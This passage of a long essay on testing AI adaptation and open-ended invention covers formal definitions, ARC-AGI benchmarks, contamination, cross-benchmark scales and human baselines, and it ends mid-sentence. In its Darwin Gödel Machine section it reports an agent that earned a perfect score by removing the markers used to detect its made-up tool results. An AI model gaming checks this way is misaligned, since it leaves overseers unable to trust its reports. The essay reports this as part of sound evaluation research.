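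- **Novelty.** For an observer who stops watching at t, the expected error keeps reaching new heights. However far ahead T is, there is some later artifact T′ for which ℓ(t, T′) is greater than ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability.** Seeing more of the history makes a given future artifact easier to predict. If t′ is later than t, and both come before T, then ℓ(t′, T) is less than ℓ(t, T).

Here are some invented errors for a system that behaves this way:

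| Observer has seen | Error on artifact 50 | Error on artifact 100 | Error on artifact 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 10 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| The first 40 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| The first 90 | – | 2 | 7 |

The errors rise from left to right, which is novelty, and fall from top to bottom, which is learnability.

A television that shows random static fails both conditions. No two frames are alike, but frame 200 is exactly as hard to predict as frame 50, so every number in a row is the same. Once the observer knows how bright the static usually is, more watching doesn't make the frames any easier to predict. An agent that seeks unpredictability would still keep watching forever.

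A chess program that learns by playing itself can be treated as a series of artifacts, one for each version. Each version may surprise someone who has studied only the early ones, and studying later versions makes the play easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly in this way, as open-ended within its narrow domain. If the chess program stops improving at version 500, version 900 is no harder to predict than version 500, and the program no longer meets the novelty condition. This holds even if it can beat everyone in the world, because the definition does not depend on how good the artifacts are.

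A research community seems to pass the test. A physicist who stopped reading in 1900 would be fairly poor at guessing the papers of 1920 and hopeless at guessing those of 2000, while one who kept reading until 1990 would be much better at guessing those of 2000. But someone who can't understand the papers learns nothing from seeing more of them, so for that observer the community fails the learnability condition. The strict inequality is also too demanding in practice, because a single paper that improves nobody's predictions would violate it. A tester would have to settle for a trend over a limited period.

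Unfortunately, some trivial systems also pass. One example is a running total that rises by one when a fair coin lands heads and falls by one when it lands tails. After t tosses, the best prediction of the total at toss T is the current total, and the expected squared error is T − t. This error grows as T moves further into the future and shrinks as t approaches T, so the running total meets both conditions for as long as the tossing continues.

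Hughes and colleagues' framework allows an answer to this kind of case, because observers choose the error measure according to what they find interesting. An observer who doesn't care about the total can choose a measure that ignores it. But then most of the judgment about what counts as invention comes from that choice, and none from the formula. An observer would find it hard to tell a research field that was making progress from one that drifted between fashions, unless they already knew what progress looked like.

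### Counting what a system produces

Two older measures use counts instead of a predicting observer. The first comes from a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains walkers to cross them. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), Wang, Lehman and colleagues keep a running count of the new courses the program creates and solves. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers the program had produced so far, and if some walker later learned to cross it. The original program's count levelled off after roughly 20,000 rounds of training, while the enhanced version's count was still climbing at 60,000.

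That is a useful comparison between two versions of the same program. Requiring that a walker eventually succeed rules out impossible courses, which any random generator could produce in bulk. But a generator could still inflate the count with a long series of courses, each slightly rougher than the last. Poor generalization can also raise the count. Suppose a walker in one program learns a general way of crossing rough ground from its first ten courses, so the next hundred are too easy to count. If another program's walkers have to learn each of those hundred courses separately, that program will get a much higher count.

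The other measure comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers build simulated worlds of evolving creatures. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) describe it in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. The tester first decides what counts as a component, such as a gene or a species. Each component has a counter, called its activity, that goes up by one for every time step it exists. A gene that appears at step 5 and disappears at step 105 ends with an activity of 100. The idea is that evolution tends to eliminate useless components, so one that lasts is probably doing something useful.

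Some components last by luck, so the tester also runs a "neutral shadow", a copy of the world with the same birth and death rates in which chance alone determines what survives. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as adaptive. Bedau and colleagues then look at whether new components keep showing adaptive activity, and whether the number of components or their average activity keeps growing. By these statistics, the fossil record showed unbounded adaptive activity, but the artificial world they examined did not.

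Three years later, Alastair Channon reported in *Passing the ALife Test* (2001) that Geb passed the test. Geb is a simulated world in which creatures with small neural networks fight and reproduce on a grid. That is an achievement in artificial life, but the test must leave out much of what people mean by invention, because it puts Geb in the same class as the biosphere.

The statistics can also go up for uninteresting reasons. A useless gene that sits next to a vital one will outlast anything in the shadow, because creatures inherit the two together. Similarly, if language-model agents share computer programs, an old copyright notice at the top of a popular file would score very highly because the agents copy it along with the file. Making the world larger gives more kinds of creature room to survive. And as with the cube's 900 positions, a tester can increase the number of components by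 dividing them more finely.

### Tests of language models

Much of the recent work on exploration and invention by language models gives the model a fairly definite target. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine a few starting elements, such as water and earth, to discover new ones. Most models found fewer elements than people did, although OpenAI's o1 found more. People tended to favour elements that seemed likely to lead to many further combinations, while most models mainly tried whatever they had used least.

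The game has no endpoint that players must reach, so it comes closer to free exploration than ARC-AGI-3 does. However, its list of recipes is fixed, and many of them are on the internet. Players get nothing for a sensible combination that the designers left out. o1 is also an old model by now, so the result is weak evidence about the current gap, if there still is one.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own software. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, because they may lead to good ones later. The search has no endpoint, but versions are scored on a benchmark of software problems, where the score rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to get the agent to stop making up the results of tools it hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they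 relied on to detect made-up results, which was an unexpected solution but not one that anyone would want to reward.

Experts can score work that has no set goal, but their scores for an idea can change once someone has carried it out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had researchers in language technology judge research proposals without knowing who had written them. The judges rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying it out. When other experts reviewed the finished projects, the scores for the model's ideas, including those for novelty, had fallen significantly more than the scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas now scored higher on several measures.

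The ranking is out of date because the model is from 2024. The fall in the scores matters more to test designers, because it shows how badly a panel of experts can misjudge an idea before anyone has tried it.

AI research is a convenient place to look for invention because others can usually measure the improvement from a better training method. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers "No", based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval test. Automating a whole field of research is much harder than having one good idea, so current models may still be capable of a good deal of invention.

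### ARC-AGI-4

The ARC Prize Foundation has run into the same problem because it is running out of games that the best models can't win. When it published GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026, it described the goals in ARC-AGI-3 as "closed-ended" and said it was exploring how to evaluate "open-ended innovation" and systems that improve themselves. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets what the organisers call the "invention gap" through tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones.

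The foundation has published very little about how this will work. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, an entry for the foundation's earlier puzzles, includes a design sketch for ARC-AGI-4 but notes that ARC-AGI-4 has no official release material.

The gap may be narrower than its name suggests. ARC Prize has written that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery", but Faisal reports that the foundation now accepts that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. Its examples are OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It is hard not to call these discoveries. The older claim now holds only in that people posed the problems. In 1859, Bernhard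 Riemann had to notice for himself that there was something worth conjecturing.

Posing a good problem is much harder to score than solving one. Testers could have systems rediscover something that people already know to be valuable. Case and Danger's program does this on a small scale, by recovering known differential equations from sparse and noisy data. The tester then has an answer to check against, but that answer may be in a language model's training data, and a system that finds a different and better idea would fail. If ARC-AGI-4 uses invented worlds, as its predecessor did, the designers can avoid answers that a model has already seen. They will still have to decide in advance which inventions to reward, so the benchmark would test whether a system can find ideas the designers had already had.

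### Who decides what counts

Some dependence on an observer seems unavoidable. The coin's running total meets the formal definition unless somebody decides that totals are uninteresting, and both counting methods need somebody to decide when two things are different. As with the reference models in Hernández-Orallo's test, a tester can publish which observer they used, for instance a particular language model with a particular error measure, so that others can repeat the measurement. The tester can also check whether the ranking holds with another observer. Neither step shows that the observer's standard of novelty is a worthwhile one.

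Human judges can recognise a good idea that no scoring rule covers. An adult can see that turning the cardboard box into a periscope is clever without having periscopes on a list. Judges also know that the copyright notice is not an invention. But they are expensive, they disagree, and the experiment with research proposals suggests that they respond to how an idea sounds. Having them judge finished work instead helps with this last problem, but it takes a hundred hours per idea. Judges may also have trouble assessing the work of a system that knows more than they do.

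Later usefulness is harder to fake. Bedau tried to measure it in evolution with his statistics, and *Towards a Comparison of Evolutionary Creativity in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Skusa and Bedau, 2002) adapted them to human technology by raising a patent's counter when later patents cite it. The obvious objection is that usefulness can take longer to appear than any benchmark can wait. Apollonius wrote his treatise on ellipses and related curves around 200 BC, and Kepler found that planets move in ellipses some 1,800 years later, so a benchmark that stopped in 100 BC would have scored Apollonius too low.

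For a test of human-like intelligence, a short-term version of usefulness still seems the best of these options, because the inventions that matter in Oudeyer's account are those people share and pass on. An evaluator could let one agent spend ten hours in a simulated workshop with no instructions, give whatever it made to a second agent, and then test the second agent on 50 newly drawn tasks that neither had seen. Suppose the second agent completes 18 tasks with no tools, 27 with tools from an inventor that chose its projects at random, and 30 with the first agent's tools. Of the 12 extra tasks, nine came from having any tools at all and only three from the first agent's choice of what to make.

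This criterion is also fixed, and developers would soon train agents to make a single multipurpose tool. Drawing the tasks from a different domain each time would make that harder. The criterion would also give no credit for a song, or for a new game that the second agent would rather play than do the tasks. Human judges would have to assess those, or the evaluator could leave the game with some people and check whether they still play it a week later.

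## Keeping tests new and scores comparable

A test of adaptation works only while its tasks are unfamiliar. Once a test becomes well known, developers learn its format and can train their systems for it. Faisal reports that the winning competition score on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that ARC-AGI-3 was nearly used up about six months after its launch. Testers therefore have to keep making new tasks, and they need a way to compare a system that took last year's test with one that took this year's.

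### How a test gets used up

A model can become familiar with a type of task even if it has never seen the secret test tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the ARC puzzles, which people see as coloured grids but language models receive as grids of digits that stand for colours. The testers' prompt doesn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the colours. Even so, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the same code ARC-AGI uses.

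The code matching numbers to colours is arbitrary, so the model had almost certainly learned it in training. That alone isn't very damaging, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and knowing that 3 means green hardly helps anyone find a rule. But a model that recognises this kind of puzzle may also have practised on many of them.

The ARC Prize Foundation describes how such practice could work:

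1. A developer asks a model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then starts again with the improved model.

This loop can produce millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles are of the same type as the public ones, most of them will resemble something the model has already practised, leaving it little to work out during the test. The foundation believes this happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. Chollet and colleagues admit they can't measure how much it raised scores. At least one team, the 2025 competition winner NVARC, openly generated puzzles and relied heavily on this synthetic data, although it also trained its model further during the test.

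A system prepared in this way may be very good at the puzzles, but by Chollet's account much of that skill comes from its developers' preparation rather than from the system's own intelligence.

Practice on a known format can't explain all recent progress. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions a set of puzzles from a game that the group keeps secret. Models have improved at these puzzles too, though their developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game.

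Tests also lose value even when everyone is honest. Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, call this "the trap of developers' experience". To improve a system, developers have to look at the problems it failed on, and some of their own understanding of those problems ends up in the next version.

### Defences and what they cost

The most common defence is a private test set, whose tasks the tester keeps from developers. ARC-AGI-2 came with hundreds of public puzzles for practice, but ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The hidden games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so a developer who generates lookalikes of the public games will miss much of what the hidden ones contain. However, developers also have little to practise on, and outsiders have to trust the tester's description of what the test covers.

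Tasks are hard to keep secret because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company that runs it. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain any data, and it keeps web search off because a search could reveal a task. It accepts that some tasks may still leak over time, so it calls this set "semi-private". The fully private games are safer, but the strongest commercial models aren't tested on them because they can't enter the offline competition.

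ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores rise to match public scores, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier. For ARC-AGI-3, under its current policy, ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private games, so a leak would widen the gap instead of closing it. Once a model scores close to 100% on both sets, the comparison can't reveal a leak.

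The ARC Prize Foundation also set up a small studio to make the games by hand, with each developer working on three or four at a time. The developers started with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow and wrote their own. Coming up with ideas was often harder than programming. The studio tested 414 candidate games on people, and the three sets contain 135 games. Handmade tasks are more varied than the output of a simple generator, but people also made the ARC-AGI-1 and 2 puzzles by hand, and that didn't prevent lookalikes.

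A studio can run out of ideas and start repeating itself. To catch this, the foundation checks whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. For example, if each game takes a 200-line program to solve, the separate solutions total 400 lines, and the pair fails the check if a single program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both.

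This is a lenient standard. If two 200-line solutions shared 160 lines, a combined program would need those 160 lines plus 40 more for each game, or 240. That is only 40% shorter than the original 400, so the games would count as distinct even though they share four-fifths of their logic. The check also depends on the programmer's skill, because nobody can be sure they have found the shortest program. It compares the games only with one another, and a model may have been exposed to something similar elsewhere. The designers did try to avoid resembling existing video games.

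The foundation also checked how easily a player could win by luck. It had programs press keys at random for up to a million steps, and mapped the situations a player can reach in order to estimate the chance of winning by accident. Its limit is one win in 10,000 attempts, but opening levels can exceed this, and in the opening level of one published game the chance is exactly 1 in 355. If attempts are independent, a program that makes 1,000 random attempts has about a 94% chance of winning that level, and about a 10% chance of winning a level at the limit. The limit is therefore not enough without the penalty for extra actions. It also doesn't protect against systematic search, which is much more efficient than random play.

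Procedural generation, in which a program builds tasks from rules and random choices, costs far less than a studio. It can supply a new game for every test, and the tester can control the difficulty, as in the artificial worlds with withheld rules. But anyone who obtains the generator, or works out how it behaves, can produce unlimited practice games like those in the test. Random games may also have little to do with the problems people face, which was probably the problem with the early universal intelligence tests.

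### AI GameStore

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) start from games that people already enjoy, to try to keep the low cost of automatic generation without its randomness. They argue that people design games as small versions of real activities, so a representative sample of all the games people could invent would draw on most of the abilities people need. They would weight each game by how likely people are to create and spread it. This gives testers a rule for choosing environments to test human-like intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula lacks.

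Their system makes a game in several steps:

1. It collects the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, along with 500 independent games from Steam, a store for computer games.
2. It keeps games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5.
3. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks out those that players can play within a few minutes, that produce a score, and that need little specialised knowledge. This left 100 games.
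4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes a simplified version of each game from a description, then tests it and fixes the faults.
5. A person plays the result and asks for changes in plain language until the game works well.

The last step took 4.7 rounds on average, and a finished game took about half an hour. The researchers did all the refining themselves, although they think people recruited online could do it.

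Next, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes per game, and seven models played as well. Because the models respond too slowly for live play, the software paused the game every second while the model chose its next key presses. The best models scored about 8% of the human median, and many of them needed at least 20 minutes for a game that people played in two.

The 8% is easy to misread because it is a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to low scores. Ying and colleagues set the human median to 100 in each game and raise any score below 1 to 1 before taking the mean. A model that scored 30 in 65 games and 1 in the other 35 would get about 9 overall, while its ordinary average would be about 20. With a minimum of 0.1 instead of 1, the same play could score as low as 4. The real models had a similar split, making some progress in roughly two-thirds of the games, usually reaching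 10% to 30% of the human level, and almost none in the rest. The models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results are also weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026.

The scores measure learning less than the project's name might suggest. Three raters judged how much each game requires each of seven abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was only 0.52 for discovering hidden rules and 0.20 for memory. The models also received a description of each game. Most of the games therefore test whether a player can quickly do well when the rules are fairly clear. Models did particularly badly on the few games that require memory or learning the rules.

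Famous games probably can't be new to a model, since a game with 10,000 reviews is likely to have guides and discussions all over the internet. The rebuilt games use new code, but Ying and colleagues found that people rated their mechanics as very similar to the originals (85.6 out of 100, against 16.8 for unrelated games). This similarity makes the sample more faithful to human games but also makes the games less novel. Familiarity evidently wasn't enough for the models tested to do well, and some of the human players may have known the originals too. Familiarity could matter much more for a model quick enough to use what it learned in training.

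The researchers' remedy is to change the rules. They asked two students to play 30 of the games and invent a variant of each. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a platform; in the variant, the cat can leave the platform to chase the mouse, but sees only what is in its line of sight. The models did not play these variants. If they had, a tester could have compared the drop in their scores with the drop in people's. A much larger drop for the models would suggest that they had been relying on what they knew about the original games.

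Ying and colleagues released ten of the games and kept 90 private. Unlike the public games in ARC-AGI-3, these ten were meant to resemble the full set, and models score similarly on the two. Releasing them lets outsiders see what the test is like, but it also gives developers a good template for making similar games. The match is imperfect, since the public games require more than twice as much planning on average (2.20 against 0.95).

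### Worlds with other rules

All these games rely on objects, space and other things developers understand from their own lives. Xu and Ren propose to remove this advantage with an "artificial open world", in which even the laws of nature would be different. A program would scatter positive and negative particles through a space and generate the equations for how they affect one another. Particles would combine into larger things with their own laws. The basic laws would stay fixed while some higher-level ones kept changing, much as the physics of air stays the same while the weather changes.

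The system being tested would control a body in this world and perceive its surroundings only roughly. In each problem, it would have to find actions that lead from a current state to a target state. Xu and Ren would measure how quickly the system improves, what level it reaches, and how far its performance drops when the laws change.

Developers could examine everything after a test, because the next test would use a world with different laws. This would help researchers learn from failures, which is hard when tests are kept secret. The program that generates the worlds would have to produce laws easily while leaving no easy shortcut for working them out.

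Xu and Ren haven't built such a world, and two of their requirements are hard to meet together. Its laws should differ enough from ours that knowledge of the real world doesn't help, but it should be similar enough that a system which adapts to it would also adapt to reality. They argue that our world is similar to one instance of what their program could generate, so even a system trained on many generated worlds would have learned something useful. The proposal depends on this claim, and there is no evidence for it yet. A system could become excellent at random particle worlds and still be unable to function in an office. People might also do badly in such a world, which would make it a poor test of what is distinctive about them.

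### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Replacing a test makes its scores fresh but breaks the record. Going from 80% on an old test to 40% on a new one may be a large improvement if the new one is much harder. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks with this formula:

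score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point.

Suppose systems A and B have taken an old test and a new one, and system C has taken only the new one:

| System | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 |
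| C | – | 73% | 3 |

The formula depends only on differences, so the tester has to choose a zero point and a unit. Here the old test gets a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts A at 0 and B at 1. Their scores on the new test then give it a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. C's 73% on the new test corresponds to an ability of 3, and the formula predicts C would have scored 95% on the old test. C is two units ahead of B, twice B's lead over A.

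The comparison depends on the systems that took both tests. If B had scored 50% on the new test instead of 27%, the new test would have a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, and C's 73% would put it at only 1.5. Testers therefore need many shared systems, and have to run them while they are still available. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of those possible for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, and used a computer to find the values that best fit the remaining scores.

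The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to new results as they arrive. Epoch AI calculates it from 59 benchmarks, and it now covers 264 models. The group first corrects the scores for lucky guesses and known errors in the questions. For example, one set of mathematics problems had an error rate of 43%, so a model that got 57% would count as having a perfect score. Epoch AI uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It refits everything when new data comes in, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it.

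The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Still, the formula predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Epoch AI isn't sure why scores on such different benchmarks rise together. There may be an underlying general ability, or companies may work on every area at once.

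If companies improve each area separately with more training data, a model can rise on the index without getting better at learning. Most of the index's benchmarks test what a model can already do. The index includes ARC-AGI-1 and 2 but not ARC-AGI-3, where some models with similar puzzle scores get very different results. Putting a test of learning on this scale would partly hide the difference it was designed to reveal. A separate scale for tests of adaptation would be better, but it would need several such tests with results for many of the same systems.

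The calculation also assumes that a benchmark stays equally difficult. Suppose C would have scored 50% on the new test, but its developer raised this to 73% by training it on similar questions. C's estimated ability would rise from 2 to 3, as large a difference as the one between A and B, and nobody could tell the cause from the calculation. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that companies that publish their models' weights optimise more aggressively.

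Scores near the top or bottom are a problem even without any preparation. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% corresponds to an ability 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and 99.9% to one 6.9 units above, so a lucky answer or two can look like a large improvement. A perfect score would correspond to infinite ability, although the fitting procedure penalises extreme values. Hardly any model does well on the newest benchmarks yet, and Ho and colleagues think their own estimates of these benchmarks' difficulty are probably too high.

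They also tried using the scale to detect sudden changes in the pace of progress. In simulations with realistic amounts of noise, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace hadn't changed.

Exam boards often link two versions of an exam by reusing some questions. Makers of adaptation tests could do the same by reusing a few private games in the next version, which would also separate the difficulty of individual games from that of the whole test. However, if the old games had leaked, later systems would score higher on them, and the linked scores would overstate progress.

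### Who pays and who checks

Keeping tests new and scores comparable is expensive. Epoch AI points out that traditional benchmarks made of short, easily marked text questions no longer challenge the best models, and that the alternatives take more time and money. The companies with the most money to spend on testing also develop the models that need to be tested.

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit funded by donations, including some from AI companies. It says five AI companies sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. Its rules give sponsors no access to hidden tasks and no influence over what it tests or publishes. The foundation names its donors, and staff or board members with a stake in a company must stay out of decisions about that company's results. If a model is already public, the foundation publishes its results within 30 days of finishing the test, so a sponsor can't suppress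 a bad score.

These rules are sensible, but the same foundation makes the test, keeps the secret tasks, runs the models and announces the results. Three academics, including the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, review its methods but don't check individual scores. Outsiders can inspect the testing software and repeat a run on the public games, but not on the hidden ones. The foundation also relies on contracts and personal relationships to stop companies from keeping the semi-private tasks, and it describes no way to verify that they comply.

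Other groups have similar ties. Google DeepMind paid for the work by Ho and colleagues, which ranks Google's models among others, and employs two of the five authors. US military research offices helped fund Ying and colleagues, one of whom has a grant from OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone altered a result. Ho and colleagues published their code, which makes it easier for a rival to check their calculations.

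Developers could also report their own scores, which costs testers nothing. But ARC Prize notes that these scores often come from different tasks and prompts, so they can't be compared fairly. Companies may also publish only their favorable results. Epoch AI uses developers' scores but adds its own tests and independent leaderboards, whose results are published whether or not they favor the developer.

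Independent testing leaves some systems out. ARC Prize normally tests a commercial model only if the company earns more than $10 million a month from its service, reasoning that a business with so many customers needs a model that is good at more than ARC puzzles. A small laboratory with a new learning method would not meet this condition. It could publish its full code and ask for verification, but ARC Prize grants this only in exceptional cases. In those cases, ARC Prize audits the code, runs it on the semi-private tasks and pays up to $2,500 towards the cost.

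## Comparing machines with people

A common scale can show which of two machines is ahead, but not how either compares with a person. Testers need a human baseline for that, meaning measured human performance to compare with a system's score. People often call a system "human-level", which can mean that it does as well as a typical person, a typical person who succeeds at the task, or the best person tested, or that it solves everything at least one person can solve. These standards are nearly the same on an easy test but far apart on a hard one.

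### When people disagree with the answer key

Some benchmarks of common sense and social understanding come with official answers but no human data. In their 2025 paper on human-like intelligence, Ying and colleagues checked nine benchmarks on topics including irony, dark humour, moral judgment and what characters in a story believe. They drew 30 questions at random from each and recruited 117 people online, getting about ten responses per question. Participants rated every answer option on a slider from 0 to 100 instead of picking one, and rated their confidence separately.

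People agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions and 72% for moral permissibility. It was only 45%, which is worse than guessing, for judging whether a remark is supportive. One of those remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

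A model that scored 95% on these benchmarks would agree with the official answers far more often than people do. Calling it superhuman at social understanding would be odd, since it may only have learned the tastes of whoever wrote the answers. The 69.7% figure doesn't apply to benchmarks in general, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks.

Answer keys for technical questions can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. The official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible, so someone who solved all 99 correctly would score about 84%. Physicists can correct these errors, but more expertise can't settle whether a joke is dark if ordinary people disagree.

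Ying and colleagues make five recommendations for benchmarks that are supposed to measure human-like abilities:

- Collect answers from people, and from enough of them that another study would get similar results.
- Compare a model with the whole spread of human answers, not just the majority's.
- Let each person give a graded answer, and check whether the model is unsure about the same things.
- Start from a theory of the ability that specifies its parts and how behaviour should change when the task does.
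- Use tasks that resemble real situations, and keep some of the ambiguous ones.

They think some of this advice doesn't apply to tests of abstract reasoning such as ARC-AGI, where there is a right answer. The advice is also expensive to follow, because every new question needs its own group of people.

### Matching success and matching the spread

Suppose 60 out of 100 people think an act is permissible and 40 think it is wrong. Model A answers "permissible" every time, and model B does so in 60% of its runs. Scoring against the majority view gives A 100% and B 60%. But B's answers match the human distribution exactly, while 40% of A's would have to change to match it.

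Testers can measure this gap with the Wasserstein distance, one of the measures that Ying and colleagues suggest. It multiplies the share of answers that would have to move to match the human spread by how far they would move. If the two answers are one unit apart, the distance is 0.4 for A and 0 for B.

Language models as a group behave more like model A. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the answers of 105 models with those of people who named an example of a category, such as a fruit. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but 36% of people's first answers. People named orange first 14% of the time, while models named it in 3 of 828 answers. The procedures for people and models differed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

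The models' individual answers were not strange. With one vote per model, 92% of the votes went to an answer that at least one person had also given. The difference between models and people shows only when the answers are looked at together.

Whether this counts against a model depends on how the model is used. A researcher who wants to simulate an opinion survey needs the spread of answers. But no individual has the spread of a whole population, and a person who found the same act permissible on some days and wrong on others would seem confused. Ying and colleagues accept this, and would prefer a model that can answer consistently as a particular kind of person, so that the spread comes from combining the answers of many such simulated people.

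A system can also match people's overall success while failing at different things. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks 18 Vietnamese state exams by the average mark of the human candidates and by the marks of several models. People did worst in the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks. The rank correlation between people's results and that model's was 0.04, and the correlation was not statistically significant for any model. A sample of 18 exams could have missed a modest correlation, but a strong one is unlikely. Knowing what students find hard would therefore be little help in predicting where these models will fail.

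### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes an unusually large human study of the benchmark. The 458 participants came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each game they played. The testers told them which actions were available, as they do with models, but didn't mention ARC Prize or AI. Most games had about ten players each.

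ARC Prize says the benchmark is "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people solved each game. The designers revised or dropped games that were too hard, so the 100% is partly a result of selection. The standard is also lenient, because a game that only one person in five could solve would still meet it about 62% of the time if ten people tried it.

The earlier ARC-AGI puzzles have similar human baselines. In ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. Chollet and colleagues report that only two people attempted the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 97% and 98%.

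ARC Prize published 342 human attempts at the 25 public games. Players finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished. Some of those who didn't finish may have run out of time or patience, since most of their pay was for attending.

The game called sp80, which has six levels, shows how far "solvable" is from an average person's score. The scoring rule caps each player's score according to the levels completed:

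| Levels completed | Players | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 71% |
| 4 | 2 | 48% |
| 2 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 or none | 5 | 5% |
| All players | 12 | 35% on average |

So even if everyone had played every completed level as efficiently as the baseline requires, these 12 people would have averaged at most 35%.

The baseline for each level comes only from players who completed it. For the last level of sp80, the one that counts the most, the baseline comes from two people. Weaker players drop out earlier, so the baseline becomes more selective in later levels.

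The original baseline was stricter because it used the second-best player instead of the median. Critics objected that a score of 100% therefore described an unusually good player, that squaring the ratio made models look even worse, and that people who sign up to solve puzzles aren't typical. ARC Prize says it tested members of the general public and did not select them for puzzle-solving ability, although it didn't control the sample's demographics.

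In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to using the median player's result as its standard. It had found at least one level where an early choice ruled out the shortest solution before the player could know better, so one lucky player could have set a standard that nobody could reach by reasoning. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a poor score on one level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100% overall.

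Suppose nine people complete a level in 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 26, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and an agent needs 30. The agent scores (15/30)², or 25%, under the old rule and (24/30)², or 64%, under the new one.

According to ARC Prize, the net effect of both changes was half a percentage point. Models completed so few levels at the time that they could hardly have gained more. The choice of baseline could matter much more for a system that completes nearly every level. GPT-6 Astra would probably score well under either rule, because with the provider adapter it used about half as many actions as the median successful player.

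OpenAI wrote in its announcement of Astra that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This is accurate when Astra is compared with people who complete the levels, but it understates how well Astra did compared with everyone who tried. Astra finished almost all of its games, while most of the recorded human attempts at the public games ended early.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

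In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and collected questions that almost anyone should get right. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wanted to know whether models that can answer such questions correctly do so every time.

The researchers began with questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries. For each question, they wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but required the same skill. After checking the questions, they kept 136 groups of four, or 544 questions. Each of 18 models then answered every question six times.

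The strict score for a group is the chance that all the answers are right when a tester randomly draws four of the six answers to each of the four questions. If c is the number of correct answers to a question, its share of the score is:

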